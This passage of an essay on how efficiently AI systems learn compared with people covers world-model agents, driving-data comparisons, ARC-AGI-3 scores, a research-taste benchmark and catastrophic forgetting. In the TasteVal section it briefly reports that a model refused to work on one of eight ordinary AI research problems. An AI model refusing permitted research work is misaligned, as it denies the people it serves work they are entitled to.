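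Readers of a later essay on sample efficiency disagreed about what EMPA shows. One took it as evidence that people learn quickly because of their prior knowledge, since a known method matched them once it had similar knowledge. Another replied that EMPA isn't deep learning, so it provides no evidence about deep learning. The result shows that learning simple games quickly doesn't require an undiscovered algorithm. It leaves open whether a network trained by backpropagation would learn as fast with the same knowledge, and how a learner could acquire that knowledge.

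### How a world model saves practice

DQN learns which actions lead to high scores but doesn't learn to predict what will happen next. An agent with a world model does both, usually in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent acts for a while and records each situation, what it did and what followed.
2. It trains a network to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and action.
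3. It tries out actions inside this network and uses the predicted results to improve its choices.
4. It acts in the real environment again, and the new recordings correct the model's mistakes.

Suppose a corridor has four squares, A to D, and stepping off D earns a reward of 1. The learner walks from A to D, and at each square it replaces its prediction with the reward plus 0.9 times the prediction for the next square. All predictions start at zero. The first walk raises the prediction for D to 1, the second raises C to 0.9, the third raises B to 0.81, and the fourth raises A to 0.73. A learner without a world model or a stored recording therefore needs four walks before it predicts any reward from A, while one with a model can walk the corridor once and simulate the other three walks.

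In this example, replaying a recording of the walk would work just as well. But a world model can also predict the results of actions that the learner never tried in that place. Its mistakes can build up, though. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, an imagined sequence of 15 steps is free of mistakes 86% of the time, but a sequence of 100 steps is free of mistakes only 37% of the time.

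### Two hours of Atari

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model with planning. Its agent turns each screen into a compact list of numbers and learns to predict how the list will change. Before acting, it tries several candidate actions in the model and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. It then trains itself to choose the actions this search rated best. It also re-evaluates old recordings with its current model, so poor early play remains useful.

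The team tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. Researchers usually put such scores on a scale where random play is 0 and the human score is 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

| Game | Random | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
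| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The average over all 26 games was 2.43, but Breakout and Demon Attack account for about two fifths of that, so the median of 1.29 is a better guide. The agent beat the human score on 15 games and fell short of it on 11.

This result is remarkable because the agent started from scratch on each game and the person didn't. It suggests that the 924 hours in the Frostbite comparison reflect DQN rather than deep learning in general. But the games where the agent wins mostly reward fast reactions and give points often. It does badly where points are rare or the player has to explore a large area, which is where a person's knowledge of doors, keys and mazes helps most. A world model also wasn't essential to the average. BBF, which has none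 and reuses its recordings heavily, averaged 2.25, though its median was lower, at 0.92.

Inborn objectives might help with exploration. Agent57, a DeepMind program that gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, though with far more than two hours of play. Evolution may have built curiosity into the brain as one of its rewards, so some of the difference in how much data people and programs need could come from what they try to do.

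### Diamonds from recorded play

Minecraft is a larger world than an Atari game. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied world models to this task. Its agent, Dreamer 4, had to learn entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not interact with the game until its final test.

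Its training had three phases. It first learned to compress video frames and to predict the next frames from earlier ones and the player's actions. It then learned to predict what the recorded players would do and which events counted as success in each of 20 tasks. Finally, it practised on sequences it generated itself, scoring them with the reward predictor from the second phase. It used a form of temporal-difference learning to estimate how much reward would come after the end of each sequence.

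In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed for mining diamonds, 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. A version of Google's Gemma 3 model trained to imitate the players Dreamer 4 learned from made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Hafner and colleagues found that practice in imagination improved on imitation most at the hardest steps.

The model learned mostly by watching video. When it was trained on all the video but only 100 hours of recorded key presses and mouse movements, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had all the recorded actions. When the team supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model still predicted their effects fairly well in two strange-looking regions that it had seen only in unlabelled video. People may benefit in a similar way from watching others cook or drive.

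The 2,541 hours of recordings amount to about 159 waking days, much less than a childhood. But the people recorded already understood the game, so the agent gained some of their knowledge. It also followed a fixed list of tasks, so it didn't have to work out that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Its model used only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so the agent could lose track of what was behind it.

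*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, compares this recipe to the way developers train language models, where a single network both predicts and acts.

A commenter on the essay about sample efficiency pointed out that people can also plan in large steps, which these agents mostly can't do. A person planning a trip thinks about driving to the station and catching a train, not about thousands of muscle movements. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 predict one small step at a time, so simulating a long plan is slow and errors can accumulate.

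### Should imagined practice count?

Byrnes objects that counting only real experience leaves out most of the learning. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that trained on 40 million games against itself. If somebody showed that it needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, he would find that interesting but would still care about the 40 million. He adds that a person playing chess in their head takes in little else, so imagined practice mostly replaces real experience instead of adding to it.

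Another reader suggested that most human simulation could be unconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than real time. Byrnes found this implausible. Studies of rats give some evidence for fast replay. During rest and sleep, their place cells repeat sequences from earlier runs about 10 to 20 times as fast. If a person's brain did this at 20 times normal speed for all eight hours of sleep, it would add 160 hours of practice, ten times the 16 hours in a waking day. This estimate is generous because replay comes in short bursts. In the AlphaZero example, imagined games outnumber real ones by 400,000 to one.

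Whether to count imagined practice depends on the question. For a robot that could break something, real practice costs money, so imagined practice saves money. But Byrnes is right that a comparison of learning rules has to count imagined practice. In the corridor, the learner with a world model took fewer real walks but made just as many updates.

### Learning to drive

Driving is the example that people in this dispute use most. Dwarkesh Podcast puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, and others say 30. By mid-2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers had covered 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those distances can be compared with a teenager's 30 hours, and with the roughly 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake:

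| Company | Hours of driving | Compared with practice alone | Compared with practice and waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 220,000 times | 71 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 11 million times | 3,600 times |

The podcast says that even with 16 years of life included, teenagers need 1,000 to 10,000 times less data. That fits Tesla's figure but not Waymo's. Counting every waking hour as an hour of driving understates the teenagers' advantage, because children spend much of that time learning nothing about roads.

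The distances are a poor measure of how much driving the systems needed in order to learn. Many of those miles came after the software could drive, and the companies don't necessarily train on all of them. They also train on billions of simulated miles, which the table leaves out. The companies aim for a higher standard than passing a driving test. Fatal crashes in the United States happen about once in 100 million miles, so a company needs hundreds of millions of miles to measure whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

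In his June 2026 essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche argues that comparisons like this one mostly don't reveal a missing algorithm. He says a teenager is adding a little driving practice to nearly two decades of pretraining. He also points out that Waymo and Tesla already train inside learned world models, so a lack of imagined practice can't be holding them back.

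Knoche puts much of the blame on the car's computer. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. Small networks generally need more data than large ones to do equally well, so he thinks the companies have to compensate with enormous mileage.

This explains why the finished product needs so much data, but not why nobody has demonstrated a better learner in the laboratory. A developer could train a huge network in a data centre on a small amount of driving, then train a small network to imitate it. If the huge network could learn from as little driving as a teenager does, it would be valuable even if it were too big to run in a car.

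Byrnes argues that no known general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours with minimal instruction. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He says he never meant to compare a person's 30 hours of practice with Waymo's mileage, and he agrees that the person's life experience makes that comparison unfair.

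Knoche accepts that a few ideas are still missing, especially for training world models whose knowledge carries over to new situations. But he expects these ideas to resemble existing methods and to need more computing power, so he doubts that the result would be easier. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving and some standard additions, could drive as well as a person.

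His bet and Byrnes's claim could both be right. At 16 hours a day, two years of driving is about 11,700 hours, or an eighth of a 16-year-old's waking life. Success would therefore show that a known method can learn to drive within a human lifetime's worth of data. But 11,700 hours is also 390 times as much driving as the teenager gets, so success would be little evidence that a machine can turn general experience into a new skill as quickly as people do, which is what Byrnes doubts.

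### An experiment that could decide it

A fair test would give one learning algorithm about 100,000 hours of general experience, the waking time of an 18-year-old, and then 30 hours of driving lessons. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes expected videos, books and virtual environments to be enough for almost all of an AI's training, with a little real-world practice at the end, so he would have little reason to object to a general phase built from them. That phase could include views from the passenger seat, since teenagers have those too, but no recordings of steering and pedals. The network could run in a data centre so that the car's computer would not limit it. The researchers would then compare the network with new human drivers on roads that neither had seen, and report imagined practice separately from real practice.

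Success would refute Byrnes's claim, but one failure wouldn't prove it, because Knoche could answer that the network was too small. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with networks of several sizes and measure how many hours of driving each needed. If every tenfold increase in size cut the hours needed by two thirds, from 3,000 to 1,000 and then to about 330, two more increases would bring them close to 30. If the network still needed about 3,000 hours however large it became, a missing algorithm would be much more likely.

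Researchers could run a version of this test that needs fewer resources by using Dubey's game. They could train a network on general video and many other games, then time how long it takes to finish the game with and without visual cues. If prior knowledge explains most of people's speed, the network should finish the normal game about as fast as a person, and removing the cues should slow it by about the same factor as it slows people. If the network had clearly learned about keys, ladders and enemies but still needed thousands of attempts, the gap between it and people would probably come from how it learns.

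## Test learning of new tasks and learning that continues

After its general training, a language model can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, resembles the proposed driving test on a small scale. People also retain what they learn, so a comparison with them has to cover both how quickly a learner masters a new skill and whether that skill lasts without damaging old ones.

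### How a model learns without changing its weights

A transformer processes each token partly through attention. It compares the current token with every earlier one, weights each by how well it matches, and adds up their information using those weights. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a simple circuit built from this operation, called an induction head. One attention step labels each token with the token before it. A later step finds a token whose label matches the current token and copies it as the prediction. If the invented name "Zorbin Tak" appeared earlier in a text, a model given "Zorbin" again will predict "Tak". These circuits formed quite suddenly during training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Removing them from small models damaged that ability, but for large models the evidence was mainly that the two appeared together.

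Copying can't explain how a model infers a rule. Suppose it sees that 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, and has to say what 3 becomes. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can solve problems like this by doing the arithmetic of gradient descent. The layer multiplies the new input $x_q$ by each example input $x_i$ and uses the results to weight the example answers $y_i$:

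$$\text{answer} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x_q)$$

The products are 3 and 6, so the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.2, the answer is 6. An ordinary learner with one weight that starts at zero would compute a gradient of −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10 from the same two examples. One step of size 0.2 raises its weight to 2, so its answer is 2 × 3, which is also 6. Both methods add up the same products in a different order, but the transformer's weights don't change.

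Simple networks that von Oswald's team trained on many such problems ended up working much like this. Large language models probably do something messier, because their answers often depend on the order of the examples and the sum above does not. There is better evidence that models form a compact internal summary of a task. Also in 2023, Roee Hendel and colleagues recorded a model's activity after it had read a few examples of a task, such as translating words, and inserted that activity into a run with no examples. The model then usually performed the task.

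Some researchers therefore describe pretraining as a slow learning algorithm that produces a fast one, and suspect that something similar happens in brains. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems in which one of two objects hid food. At first they needed many tries per problem, but eventually one try with a new pair was enough. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reproduced this with a recurrent network. They proposed that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex until the cortex can solve new problems of a familiar kind through its activity alone.

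In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni compared people with a small transformer on a task that involved working out the meanings of invented words from a few examples and then combining them in new instructions. The network had practised on many other invented languages. Both it and the people were right about four times in five, and they made similar mistakes. Ordinary training can therefore produce humanlike quick learning, at least for a narrow family of tasks that the network has practised heavily, but people may do it differently. Some human quick learning probably changes synapses within seconds, as plateau potentials do in the mouse hippocampus.

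### Puzzles and games designed to be unfamiliar

The best-known tests of new tasks are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the tests, gives scores of 97% and 98% for two people on the first version. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the average person got about 60%, and the best entry in the 2025 competition got 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner a year later scored 91.25%.

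ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player uses on each level with the median among people who finished that level. Because the median excludes people who did not finish, a score of 100% is above average human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

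In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from the spring of 2026, neither model reached even half a percent. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a much larger jump, and Faisal gives the scores of three later models:

| Model | With only the notes it chose to keep | With its developer's own memory system |
|---|---|---|
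| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

With its developer's memory system, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after AI could finish the games.

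The model cost much more than the human testers. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed, so $19,000 would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts. The energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. A person and a model can therefore need similar amounts of experience even when the cost of thinking about it is very different, which is the distinction Byrnes drew about imagined practice.

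The gap between the two columns comes from memory. OpenAI found that the official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95% with the same model, including a second try at its weaker games. Their software makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan.

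None of this changed the model's weights, so the 13.3% score badly understated what the model could do with them. But the model's highest score also depended on a procedure for experimenting that people had designed. GPT-6 Astra needed less help of this kind. It invented its own shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write code. It built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and patrols as it encountered them, and compared its predictions with what happened.

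### Whose prior knowledge do the puzzles reward?

A common objection to these tests is that they favour people, who see the grids as pictures and notice at once that a shape is symmetrical or that one object sits inside another. A language model usually receives the same grid as a long string of symbols. In 2025 Keya Hu and colleagues treated the original puzzles as a vision problem and gave a small network some of the advantages people have, for example by making it handle a shape the same way whatever its position or size. After training only on ARC puzzles, their networks solved about 60% of the first version, close to the average person's score.

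Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model learned from the training puzzles and from the example pairs in the test puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles also appears in the training set, so the test puzzles are less unfamiliar than the benchmark's reputation suggests. The same model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

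When people were far ahead, the objection was a reason to think these tests exaggerated their advantage in learning. Now that models are ahead on the games, their preparation may exaggerate their advantage too. They had been trained on trillions of tokens, including a lot of text about games, and developers had months to train them on games similar to the public ones. Dubey's experiment showed that hiding familiar visual cues could slow people more than tenfold. Models might also slow down if a game broke the conventions they had learned, but we can't tell from the published scores by how much.

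The games are also short and predictable, and each has a definite end. ARC Prize says that near-perfect scores on them are not proof of AGI. Still, the scores are strong evidence that current models can do more than what somebody has shown them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that even a compressed open model, running offline on a single graphics card, scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

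### Learning from experiments

Scientific research is a more demanding test, because each new observation can take hours of computing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models and human experts choose experiments. They created eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting data for pretraining. The person or model being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI.

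The team recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. If the expert reaches some score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were few problems and the results varied widely between them. Opus 5.5 also refused to work on one of the eight problems. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

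Sample efficiency here means how much experimental computing a well-informed researcher needs to improve a solution. It doesn't count the trillions of tokens that made the model well informed, or the model's thinking, which was limited only by a five-day deadline. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, did better when it had to keep thinking between experiments, so some of the advantage probably comes from replacing experiments with thought.

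The models won without being more careful than the strongest experts or having radically new ideas. Those experts began by repeating the same training run to measure how much results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this isn't a clear difference between the models and people.

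The team also supplied each problem, along with a quick and reliable score. When the team hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Choosing which problems to work on may be harder for models. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the right broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method penalises good ideas that nobody else pursued. Anthropic instead asked safety researchers which proposal they preferred in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing.

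### Why new training overwrites old skills

A model loses what it learns in context when the context ends. To make that learning last, developers have to change the weights, which already store everything the model learned in training.

Consider a network with two inputs whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old task is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 do this. The new task is to output 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new task alone lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5, because the second input is 0. The network now outputs 0.5 on the old task instead of 1.

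Yet weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, and training can reach them by alternating between the tasks. If each correction removes the whole error on its task, the old answer recovers to 0.75 after one round, 0.875 after two and 0.98 after five. The gradient only measures how to reduce the error on the current examples, so nothing in the calculation preserves the old skill unless those examples include some old ones.

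In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network to add one to other numbers. When they then trained it to add two, it lost its earlier skill almost immediately, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Children who learn the same facts in the same order don't lose the earlier skill this way.

### A fast store and a slow learner

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this by having two learning systems. The hippocampus records each experience quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap very little, so a new memory barely disturbs the others. The cortex changes slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which lets it find what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex a little at a time, mixed with older ones, as in the alternating training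 in the example above.

The best-known evidence comes from Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides in a 1953 operation. He kept much of his earlier knowledge and could follow a conversation, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He could still improve at some skills, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. Experiments on rats support the role of replay. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs in sleeping rats, and the rats then learned a maze more slowly.

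The cortex can sometimes learn quickly, however. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats where to find each flavour of food. The rats could then learn a new pair of flavour and place in one trial, and they kept the memory even when their hippocampus was damaged only two days later. The cortex seems to take in new information quickly when it fits a framework already there. It is also unclear how the brain could replay decades of old memories often enough to protect them all.

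Replay is the oldest remedy in AI too. Developers mix old training data with the new, which works well but means keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid that:

- **Changing only a few stored items.** Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model a large table of memory entries, of which each input uses only a few. To teach it new facts, they changed only the entries that those facts used unusually heavily. Its score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. This resembles the separate patterns of the hippocampus, but without a second system that gradually absorbs the facts.
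- **Turning context into weights.** In work that Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published in 2026, a model with a demonstration in its context acts as teacher to a copy without one. The copy learns to give the same answers unaided. This is the closest of the three to the 1995 theory, since something learned quickly in activity then trains slower weights. But it replays no old memories, and protects old skills mainly by keeping the copy close to its previous behaviour.
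- **Learning at several speeds.** Google's experimental design Hope has parts that update often and parts that update rarely, which extends the idea of two systems to many. Its designers tested it on models of about a billion weights, tiny by current standards.

Most AI agents rely on written notes. Frieder's agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and consults them when its context runs out. A prizewinning system that Faisal describes keeps a complete record of what it saw and did, and searches it with code. Both have a fast store but no slow learner. The comparison with Molaison is imperfect because he could still acquire some skills through practice, while a model with fixed weights can only reread its notes. Notes are enough for the rules of a game, but they are less likely to work for an editor's sense of what a particular client will dislike,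 which builds up over years and is hard to write down.

### The cost of a new skill and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models have improved mostly through more and better data, with little progress in how efficiently they learn. He cites the industry that supplies the data, where companies recruit specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or draft market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of these specialists. Reinforcement learning still needs examples of good work. If a model fails at every attempt, all of its attempts get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce, so somebody first has to show it roughly what success looks like.

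Patel's figures show that developers spend billions of dollars a year, but they may be buying more than a model needs. He also points out that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He takes this as a sign that data drives progress, because competitors can copy data by querying a model but can't copy training methods that way. But methods also spread through papers and people changing jobs.

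The mathematical results of late 2026 seem to contradict him. According to Faisal, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI's models had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Neither conjecture had been proved before, so no expert could have supplied an example of either proof.

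A checker can explain how a model gets far beyond its examples. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is about 1 in 70,000. If it can check each step and try that step up to five times, the chance rises to about 98%. Real research is harder because the steps aren't known in advance, but reliable checking lets a model combine familiar steps into a result nobody has seen.

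The proofs therefore refute a strong version of Patel's view, that a model can do only what its examples cover. They hardly affect his claim about how much training new skills require. Proving theorems is one skill, which developers had already used enormous amounts of data and computing power to train, and proving a new theorem applies that same skill. A human mathematician reaches the frontier after perhaps 20 years of study, having read a tiny fraction as much as the model. The ARC-AGI-3 results count more directly against Patel, since each game requires the model to learn something new without an expert's help, but they cover skills that take a person minutes rather than months to learn.

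In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who thought that a much better learning algorithm, if it existed, would already have been found. He noted that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and that many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover. The analogy still holds, because the problem had a solution all along and generations of mathematicians missed it. His view of language models has held up less well. He expected them to be a helpful research tool in the search for a new paradigm, in the same category as PyTorch (a programming library) or Google, but a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is hard to place in that category. The objection that reinforcement learning on checkable proofs could take models beyond human knowledge has also turned out to be right. If a simple algorithm for general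 intelligence remains undiscovered, such systems could shorten the search for it.

Patel himself doubts that AI companies need humanlike sample efficiency for much of the work they want to automate. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never repay the cost of training. A model can be trained on that code once and then serve every customer, so it can succeed commercially even if it learns far less efficiently than a person.
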